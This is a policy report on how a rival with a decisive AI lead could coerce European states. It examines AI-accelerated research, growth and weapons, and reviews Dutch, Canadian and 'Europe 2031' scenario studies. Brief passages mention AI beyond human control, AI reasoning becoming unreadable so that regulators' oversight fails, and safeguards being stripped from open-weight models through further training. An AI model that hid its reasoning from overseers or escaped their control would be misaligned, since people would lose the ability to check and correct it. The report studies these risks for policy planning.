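# Risks to European states from a rival with a decisive AI advantage, and how they could protect themselves

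## What a decisive AI advantage is, and where European states stand

A decisive AI advantage is a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) large enough to let its holder impose its will on others with losses it is willing to accept. European states have reason to study how a rival might use such an advantage against them, because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI. "Europe" here means the EU and its member states, the United Kingdom, Norway and the other European democracies. Some figures below cover only the EU and are labelled as such.

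In late 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, restricted a model called GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it had approved. In testing, the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A small EU member state on the Baltic, whose ministries, hospitals and grid operator run ordinary commercial software, would be exposed if a hostile intelligence service obtained a system of that class and its own government did not. The service could search that software for ways in, while the government's specialists would have to check the same code with weaker tools. If the government then asked for the better model, the developer's home country might attach a condition to the sale, such as a vote in Brussels or a defence contract. Either move would leave the state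 with less control over its own affairs, without an armed attack.

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system can drop out of the category within months of its release. Building and running them takes compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. Most frontier developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough compute can run it. Every large European state is a middle power, meaning a state that has real economic or technical weight but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI.

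Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They consider it plausible that such AI will arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. OpenAI's definition covers "most economically valuable work", which arguably includes physical labour, while some researchers informally treat the automation of AI research as the milestone. That last threshold may matter most to a government trying to keep up, because a developer whose systems do much of the work of building their successors could pull ahead well before the wider economy changes noticeably.

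Measurements from October and November 2026 show that the newest AI systems are very strong but oddly unreliable. PYMNTS reported that Claude Fable 5.2, from the American developer Anthropic, leads the main independent index of model capability with a score of 65. Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that runs the index, found in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 72% of a hard set of research-level physics questions. In the same round, the best coding model produced changes that a project's maintainer would accept in 46% of real tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives 54 as the best score on the firm's test of factual recall, which runs from -100 to +100 and penalises invented answers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ran 206 expert tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they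 rated it poor at software engineering. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Progress has been quick. The research institute Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its own capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without the step-by-step "reasoning" training introduced then.

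Much of the literature sets a higher bar for "decisive" than this report does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as an actor's indefinite "ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar endpoint, in which a state with vastly superhuman AI turns a world of formally equal states into a hierarchy. Experts disagree about whether any lead could achieve that. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements from people who think one could, including the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress suddenly accelerated. Negele and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that inventions have rarely upset the military balance suddenly.

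Whether an AI lead is decisive depends on which state the rival targets and what it demands. A lead too small to intimidate the United States could be more than enough against Slovenia, and a rival would need a much smaller lead to win a tariff concession than to gain territory. A few months of superiority would be enough to extract a concession that is hard to reverse, and the rival would not need AGI to do it.

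### Four kinds of rival

A rival here means any actor that uses superior AI against a European state's interests, whether an enemy, a competitor or a coercive ally. An AI system outside human control could also be an adversary, but this report covers only human rivals. There are four kinds, and those with the clearest hostile intent do not have the best AI.

Russia has shown the clearest hostile intent, by waging a war of conquest in Ukraine. It has no frontier AI. By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. But Russia can use the strong open-weight models that Chinese developers publish, and China already gives it material support. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best ones had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January, and CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank,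 uses a lag of six months. Artificial Analysis's October tests suggest a wider gap, with the best open-weight models scoring 32 against the leader's 58 on a revised index. The index relies mostly on private questions, which developers cannot train on, so this wider gap may be more accurate, although the revision also changed which skills count. On any of these estimates, European defenders with full access to American models would have better AI than Russia. Russia would have the better AI only if Europe lost that access or failed to use it, or if China gave Russia unpublished models.

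Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. China leads the world in robotics. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites industry figures showing that it accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. China has no territorial dispute with any European state, but it has used other countries' economic dependence on it to pressure them, and its backing for Russia gives it a stake in a European war. Pressure over trade and technology, or help for Russia, therefore looks more likely than a direct attack.

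The United States has the most capable AI by a clear margin, and most European states rely on it as an ally for their defence. It could harm them without attacking, by withholding technology they already use. A US order in June 2026 showed that this is possible when it led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users. It is uncertain whether Washington would deliberately use this power against allies. One piece of evidence is a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026 and Brookings describes. In it, the department would tell countries joining Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain pact, that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. The draft is weak evidence of a settled policy, but it shows that officials have considered making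 exclusivity a condition of membership.

The last kind of rival is a company or a small group. AI companies often hold stronger models than they sell. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, a version of its top model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to verified organisations. There is a good case for sharing dangerous capabilities with defenders before attackers get them. But as CEPS observe, someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and at present that is largely a private firm. A company has no army, though, and its home government can overrule it. A criminal or terrorist group can steal a closed model, or take an open-weight one and remove the safeguards by further training, which Negele and colleagues note is already possible for some safety measures. A small faction inside a company or government might also use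 that organisation's AI systems for its own ends. Intent is hardest to judge for this kind of rival, because such actors publish no military doctrine and need not reveal themselves before they act.

### Europe's position

The broadest comparison of Europe with the two leaders, by Negele and colleagues, dates from December 2025 and includes some older data.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
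|---|---|---|---|
| Share of measured AI computing performance | about 75% | 14% | nearly 5% (EU only) |
| Notable AI models produced in 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 (without Google DeepMind) |
| Place of work of top AI researchers, 2022 | a majority | about 12% | about 8% in continental Europe, 8% in the UK |

The estimate of Europe's share of compute is uncertain because the underlying dataset captures only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines. Europe has relied heavily on publicly funded supercomputers, so its true share could well be lower than 5%. The figure also doesn't show who controls the machines, and a data centre in Frankfurt may belong to an American company.

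Negele and colleagues estimate that European developers' models are 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese systems, based on a 2025 model from Mistral, the French company that leads European AI development. At Epoch AI's pace of 14 points a year, that lag equals 7 to 14 index points. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5 are roughly 8 points apart. The 2026 evidence consists of test scores, which do not convert neatly into months. Mistral released a much larger model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that it was the best model from outside the United States and China, with a score of 38 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index used before the October revision. Open models from four Chinese developers still beat it. If those models are four months or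 more behind the closed frontier, Mistral is even further behind. The earlier estimate of 6 to 12 months remains believable, and the new scores do not suggest that Europe has caught up.

Differences in investment explain much of this. Private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Brookings, and five American technology companies expect capital spending of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. Even if all €30 billion arrives, it will be about a twentieth of what the five companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. EU start-ups are also short of money, and received around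 6% of worldwide investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024.

Industrial electricity cost 158% more in the EU than in the United States in 2023, so each euro spent on AI computing buys less. Cheaper chips would not remove this disadvantage, because a model consumes power every time someone uses it. Approval for a new data centre in the EU also takes about 48 months on average.

The EU's talent problem is mostly retention. Several EU countries have more AI specialists per head than the United States or China, but many of the strongest researchers leave for American employers, and those who stay work in scattered hubs. Negele and colleagues report fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates per vacancy for the most advanced engineering jobs in the EU.

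Size does not explain all of these weaknesses. South Korea's economy is smaller than Germany's, yet its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with Europe's three in a different year. "Notable" is a loose category that falls well short of the frontier, but the comparison still reflects poorly on Europe. Europe also has assets that the table leaves out, including control of the machines that make advanced chips. European businesses may not be far behind in using AI. In one survey, 80% of respondents in Europe said their organisations used it in at least one business function, compared with 82% in North America.

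### Who is responsible for what

No European institution has the job of dealing with all four kinds of rival. The EU regulates the companies that sell AI in its market, and its AI Office can require frontier developers to hand over information. But the office started with a budget of €46 million, less than half of the £100 million the UK gave its AI Security Institute. It also has no mandate for defence or national security. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

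National governments command the armies and intelligence services, but their understanding of frontier AI varies widely. France has an evaluation institute with an explicit national security mandate. Germany had separate groups of experts across its ministries but no equivalent body when Negele and colleagues surveyed the field. The UK, which is outside the EU, has the strongest institute in Europe.

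NATO's treaty commits members to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, though each ally decides what help it considers necessary. The alliance does not regulate AI companies or license chip exports. Its membership also differs from the EU's. Norway and the UK are in NATO but not the EU, and Ireland and Austria are in the EU but not NATO. If a hostile service broke into the Baltic state's hospitals, the national cyber agency would respond first. EU law would govern the security duties of the hospitals and their suppliers, and NATO's mutual defence clause would apply only if the allies agreed that the intrusion amounted to an armed attack. NATO could do very little against American coercion, because it acts by consensus and the United States is its most powerful member. A European government facing such coercion would have to turn to the EU for trade measures and handle the security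 questions itself.

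## How a lead in AI could become power over other states

According to one argument, a lead in AI could give one state power over others. AI systems speed up AI research, so the developer with the best systems would improve fastest and its lead would grow. Its home country would then use those systems in place of scarce workers and scientists, so its economy would grow faster and it would get new weapons sooner. Other states would eventually give in to its demands, either because refusing would harm them too much or because they would lose a war.

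There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much less that this must widen the leader's lead. The claims about growth and war rest mostly on models and historical analogy.

### AI that speeds up AI research

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

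A speed test gives a cleaner comparison. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Claude Opus 4 averaged threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. This is a large improvement within a year, but real training runs have not become 52 times faster, because the test result depends on how inefficient the starting program is.

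Claude is weaker at deciding what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to propose the next step. A separate Claude model rated Mythos Preview's proposal better than the human's 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were rated better only about 20% of the time. The second result is more informative about whether AI could run a research programme alone, because the first test included only bad human decisions.

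In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that the model does most of a task while people supervise. The share was 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them. No part of the work was fully autonomous. The figures are imprecise because Anthropic used its own model to grade that model's work, but generous grading alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise in six months.

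Similarly, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research staff now use 3.1 agent-workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. Yet more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expects compute to become more of a limit once other bottlenecks ease.

The best outside check comes from METR, a California nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the best internal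 model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure is probably so much higher than 1.9 partly because staff exaggerated and partly because of bottlenecks in the research. Anthropic had already found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

Anthropic redacted much of the report. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. European governments should treat the speed-up as real but its size as uncertain.

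### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

A one-off doubling in the pace of research would be important, but research that keeps accelerating would be far more dangerous to anyone behind. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what continued acceleration requires. They call progress self-sustaining if it would keep speeding up even with no additional researchers or chips.

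Their test of whether progress sustains itself multiplies three numbers. The first is how much algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability) grows relative to research effort. They set it at 1 because past growth in research effort has produced equal growth in efficiency. The second is about 6.5, the number of points that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds on Epoch AI's capability index. The third, which is unknown, is how much each extra point adds to research effort. If each point adds more than about 15%, the product exceeds 1 and progress sustains itself.

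Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per index point. They get it by spreading a fourfold productivity gain, reported by Anthropic's staff, over 16 points of progress. They think the reported gain is too high, so the true figure is probably lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the value of each extra point to be rising, so the current figure could be higher.

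In METR's later survey, Anthropic's staff reported roughly twice the productivity gain they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. If the newer model were about five points better, which is around four months of progress at the pace Epoch AI measures, a doubling would amount to 15% a point. That would put Anthropic near the threshold based on self-reported numbers. Anthropic is probably further below it, because people overestimate these gains and research also depends on experiments that need compute.

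Several things could stop the process. AI may run out of easy improvements. For example, software that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can only double in speed. New algorithms may bring gains only with larger training runs. Local opposition may also block new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

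The speed of AI progress alone doesn't show whether that progress is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, using a measure like an epidemic's reproduction number. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. METR's figure of 1.9 is compatible with a value above or below 1 in this model, so a government that waits for a visible explosion in capability before preparing could be late.

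### When a fixed lag becomes a larger gap

When AI progress speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability. METR's time horizon measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Anthropic puts the current doubling time at roughly four months, compared with seven in the earlier trend. Negele and colleagues think European models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. At the current pace, that lag means frontier models have a time horizon about 2.8 to 8 times as long as that of European models. At the older pace, it would be only 1.8 to 3.3 times as long.

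If the doubling time stays at four months, a leader that is 12 months ahead will always be able to automate tasks eight times as long as the follower can, but the gap in hours will keep growing. Suppose the leader's system can manage a 16-hour task and the follower's a 2-hour one. A year later, the leader's system can manage 128 hours, or about three weeks of skilled work, while the follower's can manage 16 hours, or two days. Some projects, such as designing and testing a complex piece of software, may only become possible for a machine once it can handle the longer tasks.

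An eightfold difference in time horizon does not necessarily mean eight times the power. The time horizon comes mainly from software tasks, and a system that fails half the time is no use for many military or industrial jobs. METR's tasks are also too short to measure the longest horizons. It could establish only that Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, so longer figures are extrapolations. A follower's system may also be good enough for some purposes, such as translating a ministry's documents, which does not require a model that can work alone for three weeks.

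The lag may also grow. If a leader made 1.9 years of progress in each calendar year while a follower kept to the old pace, the follower would fall almost 11 months further behind every year, measured at its own pace. That is a worst case, because followers also use AI in their research and can often buy it from the leader. But the models they can buy are not the leader's best. METR found that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and training on one of them had finished in July. Comparisons between published models therefore understate the lead of a developer that does not release its strongest systems.

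### From a lead to faster growth

The supply of human workers limits how fast an economy can grow. If machines could do all the work people do at lower cost, a country could add labour by adding chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) conclude in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country's economic power would then depend on the quality of its AI and the number of chips available to run it, rather than on wealth and population as before.

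The larger the gap between two economies' growth rates, the sooner it matters. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 2% a year while the other grows at 10%, the faster one will be (1.10/1.02)^10, or about 2.1, times as large after ten years. If it grows at 30% instead, it will be about 11 times as large. The slower economy would still be a serious competitor to a rival 2.1 times its size, but a rival 11 times its size could outspend it on every weapon and still have most of its income left over.

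An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, raises the much more extreme possibility that the United States could come to produce 99% of world GDP. Starting from about a quarter of world output, that would take more than 23 years of American growth at 30% while everyone else grew at 2%. It would happen sooner if American growth were even faster or other economies shrank. The essay also gives a good argument against this outcome. AI creates value when companies combine it with factories, expertise and customers, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain could go to the countries that use their systems, provided those countries keep access to them.

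Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only 1.1 to 1.6% to GDP in total over ten years, a figure Negele and colleagues cite. In the example above, that would make one economy at most about 1.02 times the size of the other. Negele and colleagues also describe the view, which they trace to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that AI is a relatively "normal" technology. On this view, its effects arrive slowly even when the tools are capable, because organisations have to change how they work and institutions put up obstacles.

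There is evidence for slow diffusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Even Anthropic, which has a commercial incentive to promote its products, accepts that faster AI research would not by itself immediately change industrial production.

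Acemoglu's estimate predates coding agents and is a poor guide to a world with AGI. But the forecasts of 30% growth depend on machines that can replace nearly all human labour, and nobody has built those. For the next several years, the sceptics seem closer to the truth about GDP, so a growth gap large enough for a rival to subdue Europe looks unlikely.

Slow diffusion protects a European state less against other kinds of harm. An intelligence service with a few capable teams and enough compute can use a better model to find flaws in software before the wider economy has adopted it. The size of a state's economy also doesn't determine how much pressure it can apply. Russia's economy is far smaller than the EU's, but Russia still poses the clearest military threat to the EU.

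### From a lead to better weapons

The strongest claim about military power is that AI could do the work of weapons scientists. A state with automated research might produce new classes of weapon faster than its opponents could adapt to them. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state defeat its adversaries in most kinds of conflict while their nuclear forces still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the nuclear threat, for instance by making it possible to locate submarines. Subnuclear dominance would be enough to defeat a European state that has neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear ally.

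Supporters of this claim often point to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with far better technology quickly destroyed the Iraqi army, then the fourth largest in the world, with very few losses of its own. Negele and colleagues report that critics see technology as only part of the reason, because Iraq also had poorly trained troops with low morale, a weak command structure and no allies to help it. The critics are right that the war can't show what technology does by itself, but it does show how badly a weaker force can fare when an opponent's technology exposes its other faults. Some European armed forces also have such faults.

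Inventions that suddenly transform war are rare. Negele and colleagues list possible examples, including the tank, stealth aircraft, early reconnaissance satellites and the machine that broke the Enigma code. None of these won a war alone. The tank needed tactics, fuel and trained crews, and opponents soon had tanks too. Those who argue that AI could give a state a decisive advantage can answer that past inventions came one at a time, whereas automated research might deliver many together. That is possible, but there is no precedent to judge it by.

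Hardware is the most serious obstacle. A state with a design for a better missile or aircraft still has to build prototypes, test them, start production and train military units to use it. If this takes five years and the lead in AI is one year, a follower has time to catch up in AI and start work on its own design or a countermeasure. The state with the best AI may also lack the factories to exploit it. The United States leads in models, but China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots and might turn a good design into large numbers of weapons sooner.

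This delay mostly does not apply to software. A state can copy a cyber weapon at almost no cost, and it can improve the command systems and drones it already owns by updating their code. Progress may also be fastest in software. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in "narrow" capabilities, such as software and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check whether an answer works, than in broad ones. Finding flaws in programs is a narrow capability of this kind, unlike running an occupation or winning over a hostile population. A leader's advantage would therefore probably appear in cyber operations years before it appeared on the battlefield.

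### What would make a lead decisive

A lead becomes decisive when it lasts long enough for its holder to use it, provided the target cannot obtain similar AI or deter an attack by other means. Stealing a government's negotiating position might take days, and forcing a trade concession might take months. Building an air force that Europe couldn't resist would take many years, and rivals might sabotage the leader's AI project in the meantime.

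The lags of Chinese and open-weight models suggest that followers have usually caught up within a year. *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (Leicht, 2025) points out that a leader gains little from secrecy if others soon reproduce its model and share it. In March 2026 the leading developers were very close on a ranking based on human votes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Anthropic scored 1,503 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1,424. Under the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 61% of the time.

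Votes on everyday questions probably understate the leaders' advantage, because weaker models can answer most of them well. Results on harder tests are less clear. On the index that Artificial Analysis used in September, at least three open-weight models scored 42 or more, while the leaders scored 53. The gap was wider in the firm's October results, but it had changed the tests, so the two sets of scores do not establish a trend. Stanford HAI did find that, on a single measure, the lead of closed models over open-weight ones grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

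Catching up could also become harder for countries with little compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Over two years, those rates would cut the compute needed by factors of about 6.3 and 2.3. A European laboratory could therefore learn all the leader's methods and still gain less from them, because it trains at a smaller scale. The methods may also become harder to learn. McCandlish redacted METR's report on the grounds that details of the speed-up would give others a roadmap.

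For a European state, the lead that matters is the gap between a rival's best AI system and the best one the state itself can use. A six-month lead would give the rival enough time to search the Baltic state's hospital software for flaws, but not to design, build and crew a fleet.

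## How the threat to European states has been assessed

A threat assessment judges what a rival can do, what it wants to do, and how exposed the target is. If any one of these is low, the overall threat can be low even when the other two are high. For example, a rival with superb cyber tools and no reason to use them poses little danger, and so does a hostile one whose tools cannot get past the target's defences.

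Russia scores high on intent and low on AI capability, while the United States scores the reverse. Defence planners often give capability more weight, because a government can change its intentions in a week but needs years to build a fleet. This reasoning is weaker for AI, since Russia's capability could jump within days if China gave it an unpublished model. A European state's exposure changes more slowly, and its government can measure it without spying, by listing the foreign AI services its ministries use and the software its hospitals run.

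Likelihood is much harder to judge, because no state has yet used a decisive AI advantage against another and there are no past cases to estimate from. Researchers therefore use scenarios. *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025) argues that forecasting the effects of AI is impossible and even harmful, and that governments need policies that would work in several different futures. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) asks readers to set likelihood aside temporarily and consider what would follow if an extreme scenario occurred.

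Scenario planning works well for measures that help in every scenario, because a government can adopt them without knowing which one will happen. It works badly for expensive measures that help in only one, because the government needs to know how likely that scenario is. Spending €1 billion to prevent a €50 billion loss makes sense if the chance of the loss is above 2%, and a scenario can't show whether the chance is 0.2% or 20%. Gomes and colleagues also go too far in ruling out forecasts. Analysts can measure how far one group of models trails another and make a reasonable guess about the gap next year, even though nobody can forecast Europe's political order in 2031.

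### Three futures for the Netherlands

Gomes and colleagues at Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations, wrote their study for the Dutch General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. The conclusions are their own, so the study is evidence of what the AIVD wanted to know about but not of its views.

Researchers held a workshop in spring 2025 with people from think tanks, government and the AI sector, who looked three to five years ahead. The participants considered two uncertainties: whether the Netherlands and the rest of the EU would have access to the latest AI, and how far AI would spread into devices, services and jobs. The second depends largely on whether AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) work as well as their developers promise. Combining these uncertainties gives four possible futures. The researchers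 set aside the one closest to the present, in which Europe has limited access and AI is less disruptive, and wrote stories about the other three.

In the first story, strong open-weight models are available to everyone, including terrorists. A swarm of drones uses AI to get past jamming and hits five container ships in the port of Rotterdam. The police don't know who sent it. Deepfake videos flood the 2029 European Parliament election. No rival has much better AI than the Dutch state, but far more groups can do serious damage.

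In the second story, AI agents are widespread. The United States and China lead in closed military systems, and the Netherlands has respectable second-tier models. The United Arab Emirates unveils a cheap energy weapon that disables incoming missiles. Within weeks, China adapts the design and secretly passes it to Russia, and the weapon makes Ukraine's attack drones and missiles obsolete. The timing is hard to believe, because China would have to manufacture the weapon and Russia would have to train crews to use it.

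In the third story, the only one with a decisive AI advantage, an ally uses that advantage against Europe. Only the United States and China have highly advanced AI, and open-weight models are far behind. Washington threatens to cut off the EU's access to American AI unless it gives up Chinese technology and most of its AI rules, and the EU complies. China also coerces Russia, using software updates to gain control of its automated industry and then paralysing power grids and logistics in regions that resist.

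The researchers then estimated how badly each future would affect the six interests in the Dutch national security strategy.

| Future | Territory | Physical safety | Economy | Environment | Society and politics | International legal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open AI for everyone | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Agents and rivalry | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
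| Dependence on the US or China | High | High | High | High | High | High |

The economy's "medium" score in the second future looks oddly low, because that story includes studies predicting that up to half of white-collar jobs may disappear before 2035. The researchers also did not score the future closest to the present, so there is no baseline. The scores cover only impact, so readers can't tell from them which future deserves the most money.

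The ranking is more convincing than the individual scores, because a state that depends on someone else's AI is less able to deal with every other problem on the list. In the third future, foreign companies control the Dutch state's critical systems and the updates that keep them safe, so the state cannot repair the damage itself. Gomes and colleagues give this as a reason even physical safety would suffer.

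Several of their recommendations would help in more than one scenario. They recommend independent checks on software updates for any machine that can move by itself, which would protect against criminals and a coercive supplier. They call sustained investment in strategic industries the best defence in all three scenarios, and suggest raising Dutch spending on research and development from 2.23% of GDP in 2023 to at least 3%.

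The study gave the Dutch service a useful analysis of misuse and dependence, but it has one large gap. It does not analyse the threat from a rival whose AI improves much faster than everyone else's. Gomes and colleagues explicitly leave out AGI and describe all recent breakthroughs as "narrow AI", meaning statistical models that predict well within a limited domain. That description was already doubtful in November 2025, and it fits even less well now that a single model can write software, answer research-level physics questions and do part of its developer's research.

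### Scenarios with much more powerful AI

A Canadian workshop covered that case. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, brought about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, to Ottawa. In their report on the workshop, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, how many developers are at the frontier, and how far apart those developers are.

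Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five possible situations in 2030. In the mildest, AI has barely improved. In the next, it is powerful but still short of artificial general intelligence, and society has become vulnerable by relying on it. The other three involve artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. If two or more actors control such systems, the main danger is war between them. If only one actor does, it becomes a "hyperpower" and could impose a global tyranny. If nobody can control the systems, humanity is at risk. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, but they think governments would be imprudent not to prepare for it.

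The hyperpower is an extreme form of decisive AI advantage. The main proposed answer is international cooperation, together with checks and balances inside companies and governments. Countries without frontier AI should lay the groundwork for agreements that the leading powers could join later. If those powers refuse, this approach leaves a state like the Netherlands with little to do beyond strengthening its cyber defences. Agreements can also fail after everyone has signed, as in the scenarios cited in the Centre for Future Generations' *CFGs response to the call for evidence*.

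The Dutch researchers varied Europe's access to AI and assumed fairly modest technology. The Canadian exercise varied the technology but did not focus on what a particular state could buy. Neither study looks closely at a rival that uses a six- or twelve-month lead in AI, still far short of superintelligence, against one small country. That case is more plausible over the next few years than a hyperpower, and a government could do more about it.

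Neither exercise is an official assessment, and governments keep their most detailed threat assessments secret. The Canadian report shows that security officials there have discussed a decisive AI advantage with outside experts. The study for the Dutch service considered dependence on a superpower but excluded AGI.

### Europe 2031

Europe 2031 (2026) is a much more dramatic account of what could go wrong. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), the 18,000-word story appeared on 11 June. Its main character is a European Commission official who cannot get her superiors to take AI seriously. The writers include think-tank researchers, academics and investors. In Europe 2031's *About* (2026), they say they meant the story as a plausible kind of future, not a prediction.

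In the scenario, an open-weight model appears in 2027 that matches Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its cyber abilities. Criminals use it for a wave of ransomware attacks, shortly after Germany and France propose a law requiring critical public services to use European AI. Organisations that switched to European AI early suffer most, because their defensive tools are well behind the frontier. The attacks ease only when the United States and China both ban open-weight frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent on closed American ones.

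In 2028 AI systems stop reasoning in language that people can read, so regulators' oversight tools no longer work. The EU's AI Office is too busy with proceedings against two American developers to respond. The US government also presses the Netherlands to stop ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, from exporting its older machines to China. With little support from other EU members, the Dutch give in, and Europe gets nothing in return.

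In the scenario, computing power runs short in 2029. The United States reserves most of its frontier AI capacity for itself and a few allies. It puts most of Europe in a second tier, and American cloud companies halve that tier's allocation. EU governments vote on using their strongest trade weapon but don't reach the required majority. European growth drops well below America's. In 2030 the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories, while unemployment rises, French debt spirals and the euro comes under pressure. The scenario ends in 2031 with an American ultimatum over ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or decline alone.

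The story's early steps are the most believable. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, reports that two days after the story was published, the US government told Anthropic to keep foreigners and anyone outside the United States from using its latest Fable model. In the story, Washington does not block Europe's access to frontier models until 2029. The order is not evidence for the later steps, such as the takeover of the car industry or the debt crisis.

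A hospital that replaces an American security tool with a weaker European one becomes less exposed to American pressure but more exposed to criminals, such as ransomware gangs. Whether the switch makes sense depends on which threat is greater and how much weaker the European tool is. A government that treats "sovereignty" as a single goal can easily overlook this trade-off.

### The assumptions behind the story

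The most thorough criticism comes from Frederike Kaltheuner, who writes about European technology policy. Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, identifies five premises that must all hold:

1. AI rivals the industrial revolution and spreads through society within years.
2. The leading models are much better than the rest, and stay that way.
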